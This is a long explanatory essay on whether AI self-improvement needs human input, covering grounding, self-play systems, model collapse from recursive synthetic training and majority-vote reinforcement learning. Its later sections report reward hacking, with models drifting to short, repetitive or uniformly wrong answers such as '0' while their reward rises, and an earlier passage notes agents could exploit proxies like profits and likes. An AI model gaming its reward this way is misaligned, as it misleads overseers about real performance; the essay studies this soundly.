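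The test of whether a change is an improvement has to be outside the system's control, but it doesn't have to be a person's judgment. A clock can show whether a program got faster, and a hidden benchmark can expose a method that works only on the visible ones. Human opinion is harder to replace when the goal is for people to find an answer helpful or a decision acceptable. An AI system could learn to predict their opinions, perhaps very accurately, but checking the predictions would still require asking people from time to time.

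## Grounding: where information about the world comes from

A model can get information it doesn't have by asking people what they find helpful, reading a document, running a program or measuring a metal bar. In each case, something outside the model can show that the model was wrong, and grounding is this kind of correction.

Philosophers also use "grounding" for the older question of how symbols get their meaning, such as how the word "copper" comes to refer to copper. A model could understand the word perfectly, on any theory of meaning, and still give the wrong melting point for copper.

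Grounding also differs from checking a finished answer. When one copy of a model grades another copy's essay, it checks an answer but adds no new information about the world. A thermometer reading adds new information even when there is no answer to check. Running a program and comparing its output with a model's prediction both adds new information and checks an answer.

### Why a model can't correct itself

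Suppose a town has 50,000 people, but a model gives the population as 40,000 in 70% of its answers and as 50,000 in the other 30%. The model's developers then train it on a huge number of its own answers. Since 70% of those answers give 40,000, the model that fits them best also gives 40,000 in 70% of its answers, so the training has changed nothing.

The sceptics' argument generalises from cases like this:

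1. A model that learns to reproduce its own output has nothing to correct it.
2. Facts about the world that it lacks or has wrong must therefore come from data, experiments or interaction.
3. So a closed loop cannot learn them.

The word "closed" is ambiguous here. The premises support the conclusion for a loop that takes in no outside information. But in the earlier sense, a closed loop excludes only people, so it could still read the web or run a laboratory. To show that AI research needs people, a sceptic has to add that only people can supply the outside information.

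### How much reality a model needs

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, expresses the first premise mathematically. Each new model trains on a mixture in which a share α is real data and the remaining 1 − α is the old model's output. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q_t the distribution that model number t has learned. If each model fits its mixture perfectly, then

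Q_{t+1} = αP + (1 − α)Q_t

Each round removes a share α of the remaining error, so (1 − α)^t of the original error is left after t rounds. With α = 0.1, about 12% is left after 20 rounds, and the model in the example would give the wrong population in 8.5% of its answers instead of 70%. In this ideal case, a small but steady supply of real data eventually removes almost all of the error.

Zenil is more interested in the case where α shrinks, arguing that a self-improving system should come to rely mostly on its own output. If α starts at 0.1 and halves each round, the fraction of the error that remains is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never falls below about 81%. The model would still give the wrong population in about 57% of its answers, however long the training continued.

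According to Zenil, the system inevitably degenerates as α approaches zero. The equation alone doesn't imply this, because it matters how fast α falls. If α is 0.1 in the first round, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, it also approaches zero, yet the error eventually disappears, although it takes more than 500 rounds just to halve. Zenil's stronger conclusion needs a further assumption, that each round adds a random error that doesn't get smaller over time. Real data pull the model back towards the truth, and as α shrinks the pull becomes too weak to cancel the new errors. (Learning from finite samples also costs the model some of its variety, which is a separate problem.)

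The equation describes a model that imitates all of its predecessor's output, right or wrong, so it leaves out selection. If a verifier rejected every answer of 40,000, training on the rest would correct the model in a single round even with α at zero, because the verifier would supply the information about the town. Zenil accepts that a game engine or a compiler can serve as a verifier, but argues that this works only if the verifier is perfect, and that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended subjects such as language or physical reality. Perfection seems unnecessary, since in an earlier example a verifier that accepted 5% of wrong answers still raised accuracy from 20% to 83%.

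In the equation, every departure from P also counts as an error. If P consisted of human games of Go, a program that became stronger than any human player would count as getting worse. α measures only how much of the data is real, so readings from an automatic weather station count for as much as a human-written encyclopedia.

### Go and mathematics

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as a puzzle. The finished network is large and plays better than any person, yet the rules of Go are short, and in classical information theory a deterministic calculation cannot add information to its input.

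They resolve the puzzle by pointing out that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from watching games, since the best move in every position already follows from the rules. A learner with limited computing power can't work all of that out, so it benefits from finding patterns. To measure how much it can find, Finzi and colleagues look for the program P, among those the learner could run, that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

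|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the part of the data that the program fails to predict. They call the first term, for the best program, the data's epiplexity. Epiplexity can grow through computation alone. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every square, but one with limited computing power does better by learning how gliders behave.

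The first premise is true of a model that only copies its own output, but a model can learn a great deal by predicting the result of a computation and getting it wrong. When AlphaZero predicts that it will win a game and then loses, it learns from a result determined by the rules of the game.

Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more using a proof checker. People therefore supplied about one proof in a thousand.

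However, computation can only derive what the rules or axioms already imply. A program can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, but it needs outside information to determine how many people live in a town. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from data, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

### Models that set their own problems

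Programming resembles Go in that a computer can determine what a program does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both invent and solve programming puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter supplies the right answer by running the code.

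The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For any other puzzle, the reward is one minus the model's success rate, so a puzzle it solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875. This pushes the model towards puzzles that are hard but possible.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points in mathematics, although the method trained them only on code. The method also beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples, by an average of 1.8 points across coding and mathematics. But "zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

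Systems of this kind often stop improving when nothing outside the model corrects them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, cite R-Zero, which got worse after three or four rounds as the accuracy of its self-generated answer key fell from 79% to 63%. They attribute this to accumulating errors and to the questioner and solver having the same knowledge, which makes it hard for one to challenge the other. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also finds that such systems tend to recycle concepts the solver already knows.

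In SPICE, the questioner reads a document that the solver can't see. Given a passage about the solar system, it first asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later in training it asked how far away an alien planet's star must be for the planet's moon to cover it exactly in an eclipse. The starting model scored 35.8% on a set of reasoning benchmarks. Training raised this to 40.7% without documents and 43.9% with them. The documents helped, but about three-fifths of the improvement came without them, so a model can also gain from questions it makes up without a source text.

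In later systems, the model does more of the work. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes entire practice environments as programs, including the rules and the scoring, and then trains in them. Its largest version beat the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks. Starting each design from a document was one of the features that mattered most. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has a model plant bugs in real software projects and then repair them, which worked better than training on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. *SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model. It scored 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, 2.8 points more than the student reached alone. A teacher brings in information from outside the student, but as Zhao and colleagues point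 out, the most capable models have no stronger model to learn from.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, explain the plateaus using epiplexity. The model uses the same weights to set tasks, solve them and mark the answers. The loop can easily produce more data without giving the model more to learn. Some systems end up setting trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. Useful tasks are neither too simple nor too hard for the current model, so its capacity has to grow with the tasks. Liu, Qi and colleagues also think a self-improving system should look for outside information itself, choosing sources that suit its current abilities.

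Most of the outside information in these experiments is writing or code that people produced for other reasons, and those people did no further work for the experiments. SPICE used 20,000 documents, with no questions or labels attached. AI can also choose such material. Yang and colleagues describe a web crawler that uses a model to decide which links to follow. It visited 21% of the pages and achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection. These systems depend on people's past work, which is a much weaker dependence than needing people to keep working.

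### Laboratories, roads and training runs

Drug and materials research depends on experiments, because no rulebook or archive contains the answers. An AI system might propose thousands of compounds in a day, but people or machines still have to make and test them, and a trial that follows patients for a year can't finish sooner. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Even Amodei, who expects very fast progress, accepts that experiments that must run in sequence will cause delays. Simulations can replace some experiments, but researchers can only tell how far to trust a simulation by taking measurements.

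Learning from the real world can be slow. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical considerations limit how fast each round of learning can go.

These delays don't by themselves require human researchers. Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to operate telescopes and laboratory robots, and to learn from what the instruments record. Where there are no suitable robots, technicians still have to do the work by hand.

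AI research can test its claims more easily than medicine can, because most of its experiments run on computers. If a model predicts that a new training method will work and the training run fails, the failure is information from outside the model, obtained without a laboratory. An automated research system could therefore ground most of its claims about training methods as fast as its chips allowed. It would have more trouble with skills that it couldn't practise on a computer or read about.

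### The shortage of human data

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks that AI research itself includes many such skills. Designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters all take experience, and much of that experience is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt to use it would fail. Delays like these could add several years to an explosion.

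Davidson expects AI researchers to find a more efficient learning algorithm instead. People prove that one is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with vastly less data than Waymo's cars needed. This comparison slightly overstates the teenager's efficiency, because it leaves out some sixteen years of seeing and moving about. Still, if an algorithm learned nearly as efficiently as people do, a small sample of expert work might be enough to teach it a profession or to confirm that it had learned one from simulations. Reed replies that an automated researcher may be bad at inventing a new way of learning.

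For now, AI companies pay a great deal for human expertise. Transformer puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. Part of this goes on training environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and is scored. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments, says that a lack of experts holds the work back. For example, its environments for teaching models to resist malicious instructions need people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the supply of such people is limited.

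Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). AI model companies provided about 91% of the revenue. Roughly two-thirds of it, or about $400 million, went to the specialists. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also hopes to sell to Chinese AI developers.

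Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor, which would profit from that demand. Mercor's sales figures show that better models have not yet made human experts unnecessary for training, but not that progress would stop without them, since companies also buy things that only save time. Anthropic alone spends far more on computing than all of Mercor's customers spend on Mercor, but this doesn't show that the experts are inessential, since an essential input can be cheap.

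A more informative test would be whether models keep improving in a subject after a developer stops buying human work in it. For example, if models kept getting better at law using only published cases and their own practice, Reed's argument would look much weaker in that subject.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think agents will increasingly gather the missing information themselves. They argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will. An agent that acts in the world constantly gets new data, and that data becomes more advanced as the agent does.

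"Welcome to the Era of Experience" distinguishes between judging an action in advance and observing its consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, and a model that learns from such ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying evidence about the world. Human feedback can therefore be grounded, as can a heart rate, an exam result or a measurement of carbon dioxide.

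Silver and Sutton also give a historical reason to want such evidence. An agent that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it. An agent that couldn't test what it had learned would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

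People would still influence what such an agent learned. For example, a user might ask to get fitter. The system would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the reward if the user was dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton expect a little human feedback to guide a lot of independent learning.

Their best examples, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, come from subjects with exact rules, and they acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not move from simulations to the real world. Many of the signals they list, such as profits and "likes", are also proxies that an agent could learn to exploit. Coding agents are probably the best current case for their view, because a crash on a customer's computer is real feedback that arrives within seconds. An agent that gives business advice might wait years to find out whether the advice was right, and by then many other things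 would have affected the result.

### Whether the information has to come from people

Grounding requires contact with the world, and people are only one way to get it. Python interpreters, weather stations and training runs can all correct a model without human help. People built these instruments, but that is again a dependence on their past work.

Unrecorded expertise is a better reason to think AI research needs people now, but that reason may not last. Once an expert's knowledge is in the training data, the model no longer needs the expert for it. AI might also rediscover some of this knowledge by trial and error, as AlphaZero did with centuries of human knowledge about Go. But trial and error is far slower and more expensive in a chip factory than in a board game, so in some fields asking the experts could remain the quickest way for a long time.

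As with evaluation, AI research will always need people for facts about people, such as whether a drug relieves their pain. This gives people a role as patients, readers and customers, but not as AI researchers, because an automated company could run the surveys and pay the participants itself.

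## Training on a model's own output

Without outside information, a model can't learn new facts about the world and can lose facts it already has. Suppose a company trains each new model only on text that the previous one generated. That text is a finite sample, so it leaves out some of what the old model had learned, and the new model never learns it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

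Some researchers consider model collapse a separate barrier to recursive self-improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, and that a very small share of synthetic data can cause it. If so, AI companies might always need new text from people, however good their models became.

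### How each generation loses information

If a rare disease comes up in one of every 1,000 documents a model writes, and the next model is trained on 1,000 of those documents, the sample will contain one mention of the disease on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that it contains none. In that case, a model that exactly copies the frequencies in its training data will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model. If the sample contains two mentions, the disease becomes more common for a while, but a later sample can still miss it. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simplified setting every kind of document but one eventually disappears.

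Early collapse is the loss of rare cases. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data. Real models add other errors. A model may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or the training algorithm may not find the best fit.

Estimation errors also add up in quantities that don't vanish all at once, such as an average or a spread. The simplest case is a normal distribution. Draw 100 numbers from one, then fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is

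s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is 100 and x̄ is the mean of the sample. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance is only (n − 1)/n, or 99%, of the true variance. Now draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. After t generations, the expected variance as a share of the original is

((n − 1)/n)^t

which is about 37% after 100 generations. A typical run does worse than this, because a few runs in which the variance stays high pull up the average. In the median run, only about 13% is left.

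Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance removes the average shrinkage, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls reduce it overall. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The mean also drifts, and the same theorem shows that the fitted distribution gets arbitrarily far from the original. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the drifting mean causes this, not the shrinking variance.

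The speed of collapse depends heavily on the sample size. With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the expected variance falls by only 0.01% in 100 generations. In the version with documents, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the time until only one kind is left is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the original data. Taken at face value, this means people could train trillions of models on today's quantities of text before noticing the start of total collapse.

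Rare cases disappear much sooner. A case that appears once per sample on average has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, whether the sample contains a thousand documents or a trillion. With a larger sample, a case has to be rarer to face the same risk.

### Experiments with small language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block, and trained the next generation of the model on that output. Every generation's training set was the same size, and they ran the experiment five times.

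Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without the real articles, did worse but still learned part of the task. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

In one example, the first model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by writing about architecture, though not accurately. The ninth-generation model responded with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

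In the experiment, a small model got worse within a few generations, but the design probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling from everything the model might write. Beam search removes unusual text even before the finite sample does. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's.

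In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) examined how much such design choices matter. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 questions and then trained it on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, and its accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

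In theory, training a model on exact samples of its own output should leave it unchanged on average, as in the earlier example of the town's population. This loop differed from the theory because it trained on each answer twice and used a common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens. As the model grew more confident, that setting left it fewer tokens to choose from, and the share of steps with only one possible token rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% in four rounds.

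When Sumit and colleagues trained on each answer once and sampled exactly, the entropy stayed flat, though they tested this version in only a single run. So some of the loss attributed to self-training comes from settings a laboratory can change. Random sampling errors would remain, as they do for the normal distribution.

### Keeping the old data

Collapse is fastest when each generation's output replaces all earlier data, but companies can keep that data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to the original data and all earlier output. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Over the generations, the error on unseen stories rose with replacement but stayed the same or fell with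 accumulation. Replacement still made the models worse when the synthetic data grew as fast as the accumulated data, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole difference.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic. The models stayed stable because this data remained in the training set, even though people hadn't written it.

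Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear regression. Each generation adds some noise. With replacement, the next model absorbs all of it, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fit only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then

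1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The proof assumes that the company keeps the original data, adds the same amount of synthetic data each time and trains on all of it, so training becomes more expensive with every generation. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the error appeared to stabilise if each model trained on only a sample of the accumulated data, but they knew of no proof.

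The limit also applies to average error, which can hide the loss of rare features. In another of the experiments, which used pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved the main kinds of variation, but the models apparently stopped generating details such as glasses.

Accumulation stops the error from growing but doesn't remove it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) works out when the error goes to zero for a normal distribution. In its model, each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples that can't be told apart. The results imply that if the 100 original numbers in the earlier example stayed in the dataset, the expected variance would never fall below 98% of its original value, even if every later number were synthetic.

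For the fitted distribution to converge on the true one, the following sum over all batches must grow without limit:

Σ (real share of the batch) × (the batch's share of all data so far)

If the batches are of equal size, the second factor for batch t is roughly proportional to 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real data, the sum is about 1% of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the error eventually disappears. If the real share also falls as 1/t, the terms fall as 1/t² and the sum stays finite, so some error remains permanently.

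Turgeman and Tirer show that convergence is as fast as possible if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%. In their model, if 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the mean's squared error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32. At 99%, the multiplier is about a million billion, so a company that trains a few models a year would never see the benefit.

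### Filtering the output

Companies can also remove bad samples before training on the rest. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, 2025) describes experiments on news summaries and a standard matrix calculation. Models collapsed when trained on unfiltered output, but even imperfect verifiers could prevent this. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), a verified part of a synthetic dataset can sometimes be better training material than the full human-written dataset.

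A filter also determines where repeated training leads. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression model in which the verifier accepts any data point close enough to its own estimate of the truth. Filtering makes the data less noisy, which can help at first, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.1. A model that starts at 3 will improve as it moves to 2.1, but one that starts at 2.01 will get worse. A stricter verifier changes only how fast the model converges. The proof assumes that the truth lies within the verifier's range of possible values.

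Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output after a verifier had filtered it. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, they degraded badly. The improvement was possible because the verifier supplied information that the 500 images did not contain.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that a verifier can itself cause collapse, because its selection becomes biased when it has only a small and unrepresentative sample of real data. For example, a hospital that compared synthetic medical records only with those of its own patients might reject realistic records of people unlike those patients, the rare cases that repeated training on model output was already most likely to lose.

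Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that a model can prevent collapse without an outside verifier, even if all its training data are synthetic, by filtering its output according to its own confidence. The proof limits the model's errors but doesn't show that the model learns anything new. A model that is most confident when it is wrong would keep its mistakes and discard its correct answers, so the method works only if confidence is a reasonable guide to quality and remains one as the model trains on the output it selects.

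In an experiment by Sumit and colleagues, a model's overconfidence got worse when they kept only the more confident half of its answers in each round. This was a single run on one small model, and it measured confidence, not collapse, so it doesn't contradict the proof.

### How companies use synthetic data

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, AI companies keep the human text they collected earlier as they add new data, and they are getting better at filtering. Models do much of this filtering. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, researchers had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value and used the ratings to train a classifier. Yang and colleagues report that filtering with this classifier raised scores on two benchmarks by 12% and 24%. Although a model chose the pages, humans presumably wrote most of the text it chose from.

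Some companies also train on large amounts of model-written text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) cites the Phi models, whose developers used synthetic "textbooks" in pretraining. To test how well such training works, Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of data.

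The kind of synthetic data made a large difference. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than ordinary pages, which Kang and colleagues consider consistent with model collapse. Rephrased pages probably do better because their facts still come from the original pages, while the textbook generator started from little more than keywords or an outline.

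These models trained on synthetic data only once, so they don't show what would happen over many generations. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers one to three rounds and finds that performance holds up when 10–20% of the data is synthetic. The theory assumes many more rounds and purely synthetic data.

The best models have kept improving. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, over a period when AI-written text was already common on the web. This is strong evidence against the idea that training on any synthetic data soon makes models useless. It is only weak evidence about what happens when models train repeatedly on their own output with no older data and no filtering, because companies don't train that way.

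### What remains of the collapse argument

Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, a model has collapsed only if its error grows without limit or its output loses all variety. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would have been with the same amount of natural data, so models could improve every year and still count as collapsed.

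*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) agrees with Zhang and colleagues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This claim is most plausible if collapse means performing worse than a model trained on the same amount of human data. But a company that has run out of good human text can only choose between adding synthetic data and training on less data, and Kang and colleagues' results show that adding the right kind can help a great deal.

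It is still mathematically true that a training loop that keeps no old data, filters nothing and draws samples of a fixed size will eventually lose the variety in its output. But this isn't a barrier for a company that can keep its old data. The company can also test each new model against the previous one and go back if the new one is worse, so collapse would go uncorrected only if it were subtle enough to pass the tests.

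Benchmarks could well miss the loss of rare cases, since they are unlikely to include many of them. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. The danger for AI research is that models would stop proposing unusual ideas while their average scores kept rising. That would make it even harder to get varied work out of many copies of one model.

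None of this shows that preventing collapse requires new human data. The "real" data in these proofs also need not come from people. When a model is meant to learn human language, old text can prevent much of the loss, and companies that collected it before AI-written text became common have what Shumailov and colleagues call a "first mover advantage". But old text doesn't contain new slang or reflect changing opinions, so a company would still need some new data from its users.

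## Learning from a model's own judgements

A company can stop a model's output from losing variety by keeping old data and filtering what the model writes. But if the filter relies on the model's own judgement, training can make the model more confident in its existing errors.

The model described earlier got a town's population wrong in 70% of its answers, and training it to copy those answers did not change that rate. If its developers instead reward whichever figure it gives most often, the wrong figure's share grows with every update. This is a self-confirming loop, a training cycle that strengthens a model's mistaken judgement by rewarding it.

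Developers take this risk because such training doesn't require known correct answers. If it worked without limit, a model could get better at problems that no person has solved and no program can check.

### Rewards without an answer key

The most direct method is self-rewarding. A model reads its own answer and scores it, and the score is the reward.

In majority-vote training, the model answers each question several times, perhaps 16. A program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), can train a model on test questions because it doesn't need the correct answers.

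Other methods reward confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can reward answers in which the model concentrated the probability on very few tokens.

All these methods assume that a model's answer is more likely to be right when the model gives it consistently or confidently. This is often true, which is why the most common of many answers tends to be better than a single one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses this majority vote as a verifier and predicts that training will help as long as the vote is better than the model's average answer.

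### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a majority vote among 15 of its answers, the wrong one wins about 79% of the time. Among several hundred, it almost always wins.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. If the majority answer has a share p, a complete update changes it to

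p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. In other words, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the wrong answer goes from 60% to 75% after one update, 86% after two and 98% after five, leaving the right answer with 2%. With the shares reversed, the same arithmetic takes the right answer from 60% to 98%. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 100% if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had reached a similar result.

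The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. For example, a right answer with 30% of the votes beats fourteen wrong ones with 5% each.

If training on one problem had no effect on the others, this would also limit how far the model could improve. A model that was right 55% of the time, but whose most common answer was right on 70% of problems, could reach 70% and no more. It would also stop producing right answers to the other 30%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a loss of this kind. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were no longer solved after majority-vote training and only 0.7% were newly solved, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

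Training can go well at first even when most of the votes are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which, at the start, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so few of them matched the wrong majority answer, and the program correctly gave the rest no reward. This protection weakens as the model becomes more consistent. If the most common answer to a question is wrong and its share grows from 10% to 90%, the share of answers the program wrongly rewards grows by the same amount.

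### Training that helps and then hurts

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems by majority vote, treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. On competition problems, it at first matched or beat a copy trained with the correct answers. Then its scores fell, while the agreement among its answers kept rising. They tried many settings and five kinds of reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable run lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

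The runs failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting also got worse, but more slowly.

Training a model on its own judgements can still reward wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 updates on science questions. The model worked through a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem and reached the right result in both, but gave "0" as its final answer to each. It received the full reward because all the sampled answers agreed on "0".

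In another case that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found sharp declines in accuracy in three Qwen models. Comparing each answer with the answer to a rephrased version of the question kept accuracy stable, presumably because some mistakes depend on the wording. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose faster in majority-vote training than in training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

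Short runs on few problems can avoid collapse. When He and colleagues used 128 problems or fewer, performance stayed stable for all 600 updates, whereas sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one test they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, and its scores on other problems still improved. They suspect that a small set changes the model only locally, but this doesn't explain why training on wrong answers helped.

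### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines the effects of many problems, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether those from different problems push the model in the same direction.

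If the errors on different problems have no common cause, their total grows only with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful effect that the problems share grows in proportion to that number. Going from 16 problems to 256 then makes the errors four times smaller relative to the useful effect. Errors with a common cause grow as fast as the useful effect, so a larger batch doesn't make them relatively smaller.

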